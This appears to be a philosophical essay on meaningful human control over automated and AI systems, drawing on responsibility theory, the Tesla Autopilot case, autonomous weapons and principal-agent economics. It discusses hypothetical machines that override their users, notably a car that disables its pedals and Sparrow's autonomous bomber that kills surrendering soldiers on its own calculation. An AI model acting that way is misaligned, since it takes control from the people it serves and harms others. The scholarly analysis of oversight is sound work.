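To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, Fischer holds it and the laws of nature fixed and asks what would happen if the reasons were different. Take a man who stays in bed on a working day. His mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which he has a reason to get up, such as the house being on fire, and gets up for that reason. It is strongly responsive if, given sufficient reason to get up, he would recognise the reason and act on it. The strong standard is too high for responsibility, since everyone who stays in bed against his better judgement fails it. Fischer requires moderate responsiveness, which lies between the two. The man must recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent pattern,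 though he need not always act on them.

The instructor doesn't count against the learner's control, because the test holds the mechanism fixed and the instructor's intervention would replace it with another. For effects outside the body, Fischer adds a second stage, in which the process leading from a person's movements to the outcome must be sensitive to those movements. Here too he sets aside events that would have interfered but didn't. If the instructor had done nothing, turning the learner's wheel left would have taken the car left. Anything a person uses to act on the world belongs to this stage. A steering column passes the test easily, but a machine that makes its own decisions is harder to place, because it seems to belong partly to the stage of deciding.

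The mechanism must also be the agent's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them, and having proper evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew what sort of procedure she was using. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but she does so through a mechanism she has good reason to disown.

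### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza had a single human mind in view. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They appeal to philosophers who hold that the mind reaches out into tools and surroundings. What they assess is therefore a whole system of operators, devices and interfaces, along with the rules that people work under. Responsiveness to reasons becomes a condition called tracking, and ownership becomes a condition called tracing:

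*Tracking: the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the people and the effects.*

*Tracing: at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards that person because of its effects.*

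Each condition is necessary for meaningful human control. Tracking excludes systems that do their job efficiently but would carry on if the reasons changed. It also requires a system to detect the relevant facts, because a weapon that can't detect children near the target can't respond to their presence as a reason to hold fire.

One objection is that a system might behave as people have reason to want purely by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room during a Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two players. She comes back, mistakes the replay for the live match, sees one player about to win, and switches off. He does go on to win this year's match, so her belief that he won is true. But she doesn't know it, because she would have believed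 it even if he had lost. Nozick required a belief to vary with the facts across situations that might have arisen, and tracking likewise requires a system's behaviour to vary with human reasons across such situations.

Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to do it perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, which the classifier was detecting, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Nobody could have discovered this from its successes, which is a good reason to insist that tracking be verifiable. The reply only partly deals with luck, because no system responds correctly in every possible situation. Someone has to choose a threshold of reliability, and the authors let it depend on the purpose.

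Tracing rules out a different kind of failure. A weapon's programmers might know its limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders might accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have all the understanding that tracing requires, but no single person has both parts of it, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

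Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system at the time. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons had insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but Roorda had argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are sufficient. Ordering a general to consider the relevant questions doesn't make her able to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether her staff could switch it off at once. They also thought that the weapons of the time could not track the relevant reasons on an open battlefield,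 though later ones might.

Unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Liu and Xu (2025) include readiness to step in as part of "meaningful human control". Their definition in *Human-controllable AI* includes working mechanisms for intervention, so that people can correct a system that drifts from its goals.

### The partly automated car

In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. The car's sensors hadn't recognised the lorry. Autopilot could steer and maintain speed on suitable roads, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The car had warned him several times to take the wheel.

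Philosophers at Delft used cars of this type to work out what tracking requires in practice. They ordered reasons by how closely each bears on the car's movements. An intention to brake now is *proximal*, a plan to get home safely is more *distal*, and a traffic law is more distal still. A single movement can answer to several reasons. A car may steer right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, and have an early night before work.

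If only proximal intentions mattered, the Tesla would count as under its driver's control. It slowed when he braked and turned when he turned the wheel, and if he had braked in time it would have stopped. On the simple conditional that Moore's analysis suggests, he had control of the car until it was too late to stop. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car failed to respond to that intention in two ways. It didn't detect the lorry. Before that, it couldn't detect that he was in no position to see the lorry himself, so it didn't slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings. He intended both to hand over the steering and to arrive safely, and the car had no way to detect that these aims had come into conflict.

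One remedy is more automation. A car that noticed its driver was inattentive and stopped at the roadside would answer better to what he wanted, although he would be doing even less. This goes beyond the earlier defence of delegation, in which the delegator kept the power to change the arrangement. Here the driver's control improves because the car does what he has reason to want even when he isn't looking after himself. Changes to the road can help in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to cope with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had a lane that cyclists couldn't enter.

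The reasons of designers and legislators matter as well as the driver's. The designer has reasons for confining the system to certain roads, and the legislator has reasons that appear in the traffic code. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a car should follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not a driver's private interpretation of them. Conflicts between these reasons are inevitable. The Delft analysis illustrates how to handle them with a simple rule, which is to act on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one.

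Two invented cases show how the rule would work. Lucy is steering her car home through fog when it swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. The car overrides her intention to go straight on in order to serve her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on and would rather not stop. His car disconnects the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the law requires him to. The philosophers who invented John's case don't recommend such a car, and they say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

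Lucy might well thank her car afterwards and say that it had done what she wanted, but John can't say that of his. John's car tracks human reasons, so it meets both conditions if somebody suitable understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Yet John has no control of the car when he presses the accelerator and it doesn't respond. The conditions establish that a car is under human control, but not that it is under the control of the person who delegated the driving, which is what that person wanted to know.

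It is also hard to find anyone who meets the tracing condition for a car like the Tesla. A driver may accept that he is responsible but overestimate the car, perhaps because of a name like "Autopilot", or overestimate his own ability to take over after an hour of doing nothing. The manufacturer may know exactly what the car can't do but use the terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver. Understanding was divided in the same way between the weapon's programmers and commanders. Better training and licensing would help drivers both understand the car and accept responsibility for it, provided that people can do in practice what they are trained to do.

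### From philosophy to design, and to the clinic

Engineers can't build a machine from the instruction to respond to moral reasons, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties for engineers to aim for instead. First, people should explicitly define the morally loaded situations in which the machine ought to operate, and the machine should stay within those limits. Second, the humans and the machine need compatible representations of the situation. Third, a person's responsibility should be in proportion to her ability and authority to control the machine. Fourth, there should be explicit links between the machine's actions and those of people who know they are morally responsible.

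The requirement about situations extends an idea from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask where it ought to drive. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be.

Their second example is hiring software that scores video interviews by relating candidates' faces, voices and words to personal traits. It has learned from interviews with existing employees and from their annual evaluations. The employer wants a more diverse workforce and thinks a machine will be less prejudiced than its managers. But software that learns from the present staff may give higher scores to people who resemble them, much as the classifier relied on snow. Since the employer receives no explanation of the scores, it has little chance of finding out. It can raise or lower the pass mark, so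 it has authority over the result but not much ability to direct it.

The four properties came from structured discussion among engineers, designers and philosophers, so they are proposals. The paper illustrates them with the car and the hiring software but doesn't measure whether systems with these properties are better controlled.

However well a system is designed, it can respond only to reasons that reach it. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that the reasons of patients and clinicians often don't. They call the wrong involved epistemic injustice, which means failing to respect someone as a source of knowledge. One of their cases is an AI system that helps clinicians manage pain. Suppose such a system rated a patient from her records and had no place for her own description of her pain. It couldn't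 respond to that description, the most relevant reason available, and a doctor under pressure to follow the rating might be unable to make up for the omission.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio conclude that control over medical AI depends partly on who has power in a hospital and whose word counts there. Inviting patients to take part isn't enough if nobody acts on what they say. On this view, a system should track the reasons of many more people, including doctors, whose expertise a machine can also displace. This widens the gap between tracking and individual control, since a patient's reasons may be heard and properly weighed without her being the one who decides her treatment.

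### When reasons run out

Even when a system responds to everyone's reasons, those reasons may not determine one right way to behave. Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can wait, or it can pass slowly with less room than the cyclist would like. The driver is late, the cyclist wants space, and the law permits either. One make of car waits and another passes, though both respond to all the relevant reasons. If control means settling how something goes, then something in each car, rather than the reasons, controls whether it waits or passes.

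Even if the driver, the cyclist and the legislator agreed on every reason and its importance, their agreement would not settle the choice. This problem is separate from disagreement about whose reasons count, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven openly accept.

Sometimes the gap is harmless. If two routes home are equally good, the driver loses nothing when the car picks one. The gap matters in the cyclist's case, because waiting delays the driver while passing puts the cyclist at risk. A legislator could fix a minimum passing distance, which would add a reason that decides the matter, but no traffic code covers everything. The best reply is to let a person make the choice in advance. A designer decides that the car will wait, knows that she has decided it, and accepts that people may blame her for it, rather as the woman with the coin had to accept how it fell. This restores human control,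 but through the designer's decision, which the reasons alone could not have supplied.

### Good behaviour and control

A more basic objection is that tracking may show only that a system behaves well, or is "aligned", not that anybody controls it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the framework ambiguous and tries to repair it. One ambiguity is in the phrase "human moral reasons", which could mean the reasons a particular person actually has, or the reasons that bear on a case whether or not anybody has them in mind.

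Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is plainly to blame. This uses the first meaning of tracking, responding to the reasons people actually have, which stays close to ordinary control. The weapon would fail on the second meaning, which requires it to do the right thing. But a machine that always did the right thing, whatever anyone wanted, would track perfectly in this second sense, and it would be odd to say that people controlled it.

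The first meaning has its own difficulty. Suppose Pettit's kind master, besides leaving his slave alone, arranges the whole household around the slave's wishes and changes his plans whenever the slave has reason to want them changed. His behaviour tracks the slave's reasons as well as any machine's could. This isn't luck, because he would have adapted to different wishes too, but the slave still doesn't control him. Also requiring tracing doesn't solve the problem, because the master understands his household well and knows that others may judge him for how he runs it.

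A defender can answer that the household is under human control, namely the master's, and that tracing, not tracking alone, is supposed to identify the controller. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing provides people along the chain who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent bad outcomes. If it does, the account includes controllers, but they are people who are prepared and able to act, which is very nearly what Frankfurt asked of the coasting driver. The account then depends again on someone's ability to intervene, though that person is now further up the chain than the operator.

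The definition of tracing itself does not require that a person still be able to change the system. A retired engineer satisfies it if she knows exactly how the lifts she designed will behave and accepts that people may blame her if they fail, even though she can no longer alter them. She may well have had real control when she chose the design, because that choice settled how the lifts would respond to passengers for the next thirty years. But if one of them now starts stopping between floors, she can explain why, and someone else will have to fix it.

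## The case that delegation gives control away

The retired engineer can explain why her lift stops between floors because it still works as she designed it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described lifts that nobody could explain like this, because they change their own programs as they run. He concluded that the designers of such machines gradually lose control of them, partly to the machines themselves and partly to their surroundings. Economists who study organisations have reached a similar conclusion about human delegates, that whoever knows most about a decision tends to end up making it, even when someone else has the right to decide.

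### Machines that learn

Matthias starts from the principle that a person is responsible for something only if she has control over it. With an ordinary machine, he thinks, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user, because she can learn from it what the machine will do and plan accordingly. The manual may be unwritten. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is alone responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

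No manual can specify exactly how a machine that rewrites its own rules will behave. In one of Matthias's examples, the system running sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower learns by trial and error where to leave idle lifts. If there is a conference on the 34th floor, some lifts should wait there, but only for the week it lasts. In another example, a learning lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, since the system had altered its own settings after installation. Better programming wouldn't remove all such errors, because the system learns by trying things out.

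Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct every instruction. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she no longer determines the order of the steps, but she can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights, so she can test it only with examples. If the network goes on learning in use, her tests soon go out of date. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution writes the program for her. Finally, a machine that moves around on its own may do damage long before she hears about it.

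Some of these stages take away her ability to predict the machine and the last takes away her chance to intervene, but either can happen without the other. Radio signals take twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a technician steering a rover by hand can lose it in a hole even though she understands it perfectly and it has learned nothing. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child. The parents couldn't have predicted the gallop, but a parent who saw it start could have picked up the dog. If control is the ability to put things right in time, that parent had more control than the technician.

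His argument also applies less to systems that stop learning before release, as many now do, because their developers can test the same version people will use.

### Sparrow's bomber

Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to change its law and morals to suit them. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) drew the opposite conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, but its program may have calculated that guarding the prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers holding the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible, and finds none of these options satisfactory. He holds that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, because that is the least respect we owe an enemy, so he thinks it would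 be unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow gives two reasons for thinking nobody else could be responsible. The first is that a machine that learns from experience and revises its own beliefs will soon become somewhat unpredictable. The second is that if an agent acts on its own ends, its actions belong only to it. This second claim seems too strong. Soldiers act on their own ends, but an officer can be responsible for crimes she should have prevented, and she has a good deal of control over her soldiers because they usually obey her. Sparrow could answer that people follow orders partly because they fear punishment, which a machine would not. But a commander could control an aircraft without threats if she could ground it by radio.

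Sparrow is more persuasive about why there may be no such commander. The manager of an American programme to build robotic forces told him that a person would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow accepts that this would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement, because battles keep getting faster and waiting for an operator to approve each attack would slow the machine down. People would then be choosing to give up control, for the same military reasons that led them to build the machine.

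### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

A responsibility gap, as Matthias's term is usually understood, is a case in which nobody is responsible for harm that a machine does. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no such gaps, and that the real danger is a gap in control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) restate the case in *Artificial agents*, where they define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being. They find this incoherent because, if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone.

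Sparrow could accept all of this and still object to a war in which nobody answers for the dead. The argument shows at most that "gap" is the wrong word for what troubles him. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more convincing when they examine how people come to believe in particular gaps. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, while in other cases someone is to blame because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may have been unable to avoid the crash, but he is to blame for getting into the car. Negligent engineers may likewise be to blame for a driverless car's accident a thousand miles away.

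They also criticise Sparrow's remark that a human who bombed the column would immediately face a war crimes charge. They say a machine with no grasp of morality is more like a small child, and people don't look for missing blame when a small child does harm.

What worries them is the risk that such a machine creates. They call an agent's ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them its "moral control", and they define a control gap in terms of it:

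*An agent has a control gap if its actual causal control is less than the moral control that it ought to have, or at least to imitate.*

A drunk driver has a control gap, because drink has made him a greater danger than anyone should have to accept. A sober driver dazzled by the sun may cause the same accident without having a control gap. A car whose designers never prepared it for snow may have a control gap throughout a mild winter, even if the gap causes no harm. The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps.

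Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024) object in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that this account would approve a machine as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this, saying that the acceptable risk may be lower for machines, since people forgive some flaws in each other because they are part of being human. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke themselves propose that users can lend a machine their right to act. That might settle who answers for the machine, but it wouldn't give the user any way to stop it.

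In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp divides the old concept of a responsibility gap into problems of knowledge and misalignments of control.

The "control" in "control gap" means the machine's control over its own behaviour, not anyone's control over the machine. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways of closing a gap. Designers could make the machine a full moral agent, give its operators meaningful human control, which involves tracking and tracing, or build in safety barriers. Regulators could also restrict where the machine operates, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Making the machine a full moral agent would close the gap, but its owner might have no more control over it than an employer has over an independent-minded employee.

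### Choosing and limiting an unpredictable tool

One reply to Matthias is that a person can control something unpredictable by deciding whether to use it, where, and within what limits, as with safety barriers and restricted areas. Matthias comes close to this in his footnotes, where he grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, and that a society may knowingly adopt a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

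One of Matthias's own examples supports the reply. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, in places that have no senior pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. Matthias takes this to show that they did their best and can't fairly be blamed for the false alarms. But choosing which mistake a machine will usually make is substantial control. A different setting would have frightened fewer healthy people but left more sick people untreated. The programmers chose that balance, though they couldn't predict which patients would get the wrong result.

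Limits can also give control over single events. A building manager can't predict which lift will come, but she could set a rule that sends the nearest one to anyone who has waited three minutes. With that rule, the executive would have made the meeting. The makers of the robot dog could have capped its speed without knowing anything about its future gait.

Matthias responds to the statistical version of this reply that there is no guarantee against errors even when 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He is right that the figure doesn't help a stranded passenger, but it matters a good deal to someone who runs a hundred lifts and wants to control the service as a whole.

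A harder problem is that people can only limit what they have thought of. They won't forbid the dog to gallop, for example, if they haven't considered that it might. A machine that learns in use is valuable partly because it finds things its designers missed. Limiting outcomes, such as the force of any collision, takes less foresight than limiting behaviour, but somebody still has to be able to enforce the limit. Very tight limits also leave the machine little to learn. The reply therefore defeats the claim that nobody controls a learning machine, but not the weaker claim that people control particular outcomes less as they leave more of the rules to the machine.

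### The right to decide and the decision

Anyone who has managed other people would recognize this. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors may do what the top executives want, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. An outside examiner who first sees a thesis when it is finished usually has to accept it. All of these people could say no, but they rarely do if the other side knows much more and wants roughly the same thing.

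In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal begins with the right to decide and hires an agent to look for a project. At first all the projects look alike, and some are so bad that neither person would pick one blindly. Each then makes some effort to find out more. The principal learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. His favourite is also hers with probability *a*. Her favourite is worth *B* to her and, in the simplest version, his is worth nothing to her if it differs from hers.

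If she learns which project is best, she chooses it. If only he does, she approves his proposal, because it is more likely to be good for her than anything she could pick herself. If neither does, nothing happens. She therefore expects

*EB + (1 − E)eaB*

Let *E* = 0.3, *e* = 0.6, *a* = 0.8 and *B* = 100. The first term is 30 and the second is 33.6, so she expects 63.6. She makes the decision herself in 30 per cent of cases. In another 42 per cent she signs what the agent proposes, so in effect he decides. He therefore makes more than half of the decisions in these two groups, even though she has the right to decide every case.

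Now suppose that she gives him the right and can't take it back. He picks his own favourite whenever he is informed, and takes her suggestion when only she is. She expects

*eaB + (1 − e)EB*

With the same numbers, this comes to 60. But the agent now has more reason to look for good projects, because she can no longer overrule him when he finds one. If his effort rises to 0.75, she expects 67.5, more than she expected when she held the right to decide.

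| Arrangement | Principal decides | Agent decides | No project | Principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the right, *e* = 0.6 | 30% | 42% | 28% | 63.6 |
| She gives it up, *e* = 0.6 | 12% | 60% | 28% | 60.0 |
| She gives it up, *e* = 0.75 | 7.5% | 75% | 17.5% | 67.5 |

If effort stays the same, she loses only 3.6 by giving up the right, because it matters only when both are informed and disagree. Both are informed in 18 per cent of cases, and they disagree in a fifth of those.

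The figures in the table leave out the cost of effort and assume that the principal looks just as hard after she gives up the right. In the model she looks less. Suppose that each person's costs rise with the square of their effort, that she would choose an effort of 0.3 and he would choose 0.6 while the right is hers, and that her favourite suits him as often as his suits her. When she gives up the right, his effort rises to about 0.76 and hers falls to about 0.14. She then expects 64.3, hardly more than before, but she is clearly better off once the cost of her effort is subtracted, with 62.7 instead of 55.8.

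The same assumptions show what the principal gives away by having an agent at all. On her own she would look much harder and decide 58 per cent of cases herself, but her net gain would be only about 29. With an agent, even if she keeps the right to decide, her net gain nearly doubles and she settles about half as many cases. The larger gain supports delegation, but if control means settling how things go, the critic has the stronger case here, because much of that gain comes from decisions she approves without understanding.

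The principal's right to decide still has some value when she is uninformed. If one project would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that he isn't proposing that one. This works only if he can show her evidence she can check. In the model, an agent whose interests differ widely from hers is also better off withholding information that would help her investigate, since she might use what she learns to overrule him.

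Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without asking, and the principal can pay to stop him later. If stopping a project costs her 50, she won't do it to gain 20, but she will to gain 200. She has control over his large mistakes, if she finds out about them, but has to put up with the small ones.

### Competent delegates

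A better agent is worth more to the principal and makes more of the decisions. If *e* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in the example and the principal keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff rises from 63.6 to 80.4, and the share of cases the agent in effect decides rises from 42 to 63 per cent.

*The Governor's Dilemma* (2020), a book edited by Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl, finds the same trade-off in government. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, the book's "governor" is anyone who governs through others, such as a parliament that sets up a regulator or a regulator that relies on private vehicle inspectors. Governors use these intermediaries, and come to depend on them, because they lack the expertise, staff or public trust to do the work themselves. The more competent an intermediary is, the more power it has over the governor. Tighter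 supervision doesn't solve this, because it undermines the competence that made the intermediary worth using.

The book describes several ways to strike the balance. In ordinary delegation, the governor grants authority and supervises its use. She can also give a trustee authority with wide discretion, co-opt an intermediary and keep firm control over how it uses its abilities, or "orchestrate" volunteers who share her goals. None of these arrangements removes the dilemma. It is mildest when the governor can easily replace the intermediary, because the intermediary's power comes from her dependence on it. It is also less severe in economic delegation than in strategic delegation, because an economic delegator like the man with the robot mower can always go back to doing the task himself.

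A delegate's competence doesn't help the delegator if the delegate uses it against her wishes. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) works out when this happens. In this model, the delegate is a human and an algorithm informs the principal. Xu's motivating case is a child protection service in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment and a social worker decides what to do about those below a threshold. Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the chance of maltreatment is above 40 per cent, but the worker wants one only above 60 per cent because investigations mean extra work.

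If the algorithm puts the chance at 50 per cent and the worker's information will move it to either 20 or 80, he and the agency would agree in both cases, so the agency gains by leaving the decision to him. If his information can move it only to 45 or 55, he will never investigate, although the agency always would. A worker who knows more can even be a worse delegate. When the algorithm puts the chance at 62 per cent, a worker with no information of his own investigates, as the agency wishes. If he has a little information, enough to move the figure to 59 or 65, half the time he won't investigate. Xu shows more generally that delegating is strictly worthwhile only if the principal, seeing what the agent sees, would make the same decisions.

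### Tools and their makers

Unlike a tool, the agents in these models have careers, preferences and a dislike of extra work. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, nevertheless treat algorithms as agents in the economists' sense, while accepting that an algorithm has no interests and merely optimises the objective it was built with. They use "opportunism" to mean only that an algorithm's decisions depart from what its user would prefer, which can happen through unintended bias or because its designers put commercial interests ahead of the user's.

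One of their examples of useful delegation is a viewer who wants to watch more classic films and adjusts her streaming service's algorithm to favour them. She gains control over her viewing habits because she no longer has to make the same good choice every evening when she is tired. But suppose the company earns more when she watches its own films, and has tilted the recommendations slightly towards them. She still has formal authority, since she can watch anything in the catalogue or cancel her subscription, but the company has much of the real authority over what she watches. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *a* now measures how far the company's interests agree with hers.

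The information problem also arises with machines. Dowding and Taylor use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque: its owner may keep it secret, most users couldn't read the code even if they had it, and some systems are too large and complicated for anyone to follow. Secrecy is in one way easier to deal with in machines than in people. A company can show an algorithm's code and data to an outside auditor, whereas nobody can look inside a mechanic's mind to find out whether he thought the repair was necessary. But seeing the code doesn't help much if nobody can understand what it does.

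Aghion and Tirole's argument for giving up the right to decide applies much less well to tools. The principal gained from giving up that right because the agent then worked harder, but a thermostat gathers no more information about the room when its owner gives up the power to override it. If the tool's effort is fixed at 0.6, the principal's payoff in the example falls from 63.6 to 60 when she gives up that power. The model therefore gives her a reason to keep the power to override a tool, but not an employee. It assumes, however, that she is right whenever she thinks she knows best, and a photographer who overrides her camera is often wrong.

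Effort matters again when a person works alongside the tool. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans) models a principal who can give a decision to an AI system, whose choices are closer to what she wants, or to an employee, who will then have a reason to study the options. If she needs his effort, she is more likely to give him the authority, and she may spend less on making the AI system reliable and may even adopt a biased one. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) described the risk that people fall "asleep at the wheel" when they rely on an AI system.

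The delegate may also be the organisation that uses the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg discuss decision-makers who are supposed to serve the public but can hide bias or neglect behind an algorithm that outsiders can't examine. They propose looking at the pattern of the algorithm's errors. Suppose a benefits office's system wrongly refuses far more people than it wrongly accepts. That might be a reasonable choice, or it might save the office money at the claimants' expense. In such a case, Cofone and Strandburg would have courts require the office to disclose more about the system unless it can show why it shouldn't.

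## The case that exercising control matters in itself

A father orders his daughter's birthday cake from a good bakery. He chooses the flavour, he can change the order until the day before, and the cake will be better than any he could bake. By most of the standards discussed so far, he has control of the cake. He may still feel that he has missed something by not baking it, even if he has no doubts about the baker.

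A father who orders a cake for his daughter may simply have wanted to make the decisions himself. He may think that a cake he ordered is no achievement of his. Or he may suspect that his daughter would have preferred a lopsided cake that he had stayed up late to make. People tend to confuse these concerns, but each needs its own evidence, because he could lose one of these things by delegating without losing the others.

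### What people will pay to decide

Someone who refuses to delegate may value deciding for herself, or she may only distrust the delegate. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment that separates these two motives. A principal and an agent each choose one of two risky projects. Usually one project pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more. Each person also chooses a level of effort, which costs points and equals the percentage chance of success. Only one person's choices take effect, and only that person pays for the effort. The principal starts with the right to decide and states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give up that right.

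In one game, the principal gets 220 points if her own project succeeds, 190 if the agent's does, and 100 if the chosen project fails. If she keeps the decision and chooses an effort of 60, 36 points are deducted for that effort, and she can expect 136. Nothing is deducted from her points for the agent's effort, so she can also expect 136 if she delegates and he chooses 40. If she cares only about her average earnings, 40 is the minimum effort she should require before delegating. If she instead requires 60, the effort she would make herself, delegation would bring her 154 points on average, so she is asking for 18 extra points before she will let him decide.

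Real people also care about risk and about what the other person earns. The second part of the experiment allows for this by turning each principal's choices into two lotteries. One reproduces what she would face if she kept the decision, and the other if she delegated at exactly her minimum. Without knowing where the lotteries came from, she states the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each. If only the payoffs mattered to her, she would value the two equally, because she had already treated them as equally good. Any extra value she places on the delegation lottery is the compensation she wanted for giving up the decision.

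In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the experiment with students in France and Japan. They report that the original Swiss participants wanted an average of 27 points in compensation for giving up control. The averages for the French and Japanese students ranged from 19 to 42 points, depending on the country and the version of the game, or 13 to 25 per cent of what the lotteries were worth to the participants. The stakes were small, as the largest average was worth about one euro, but 89 per cent of the principals wanted some compensation.

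Ferreira and colleagues also studied why people valued making the decision. The agent was a person in one version, a computer program in another, and in a third a program deciding on behalf of a person who received the agent's earnings but had no say. A principal facing only a program has no one to hold power over and no one's interference to escape, yet principals in that version still wanted 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. Adding the passive person, which gave the principal someone to have power over, raised the figure by about 6 points in France and lowered it by about 9 in Japan, but neither change was significant at the 5 per cent level. Independence from another person's decisions had no significant positive effect either. That left a desire to have one's own decision carried out, which the researchers call self-reliance.

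This result bears most directly on tools, since people seem to mind giving up a decision even when nobody else gains it. However, "self-reliance" is what is left after subtraction, so it could include other motives. The program chose its effort at random, so people might have been avoiding chance, but further sessions showed no significant sign of this. Neri and Rommeswinkel used a different experimental design and found that people valued independence.

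The design also limits what the experiment can show about exercising control. Both players chose a project and an effort before they knew whose choices would count, so a principal had to make both choices whether or not she delegated. She was paying to have her decision take effect. If she delegated, she couldn't overrule the agent, so she gave up the capacity for control in that round as well as the activity. The results are good evidence that people value having their decisions take effect beyond what they earn by it, but they don't show whether the father, who can still change his order, would pay to do the mixing.

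Some people would rather not decide at all. Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a real choice about donations, modelled on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. They found higher rates of delegation to AI whether they presented the choice in positive or negative terms, and they examined whether people were shifting responsibility. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, clients who were more willing to blame others were more likely to let someone else invest their money, and clients preferred an investment algorithm to a human professional. People's wish to decide evidently competes with their wish to avoid blame.

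### Whose achievement it is

Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion at the board game Go, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that becoming number one would no longer put him at the top. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, start from his case and argue that automation threatens achievement in ordinary jobs too. An achievement gap, the counterpart of a responsibility gap, occurs when something good happens and no person deserves much praise for it.

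Danaher and Nyholm assess an achievement by the value of what it produces, by how far the person's own actions rather than luck brought it about, by how much effort, time and stress it took, and by how voluntarily the person acted. They don't include the power to intervene. The coasting driver controls his car all the way down the hill, but nobody would count reaching the bottom as an achievement.

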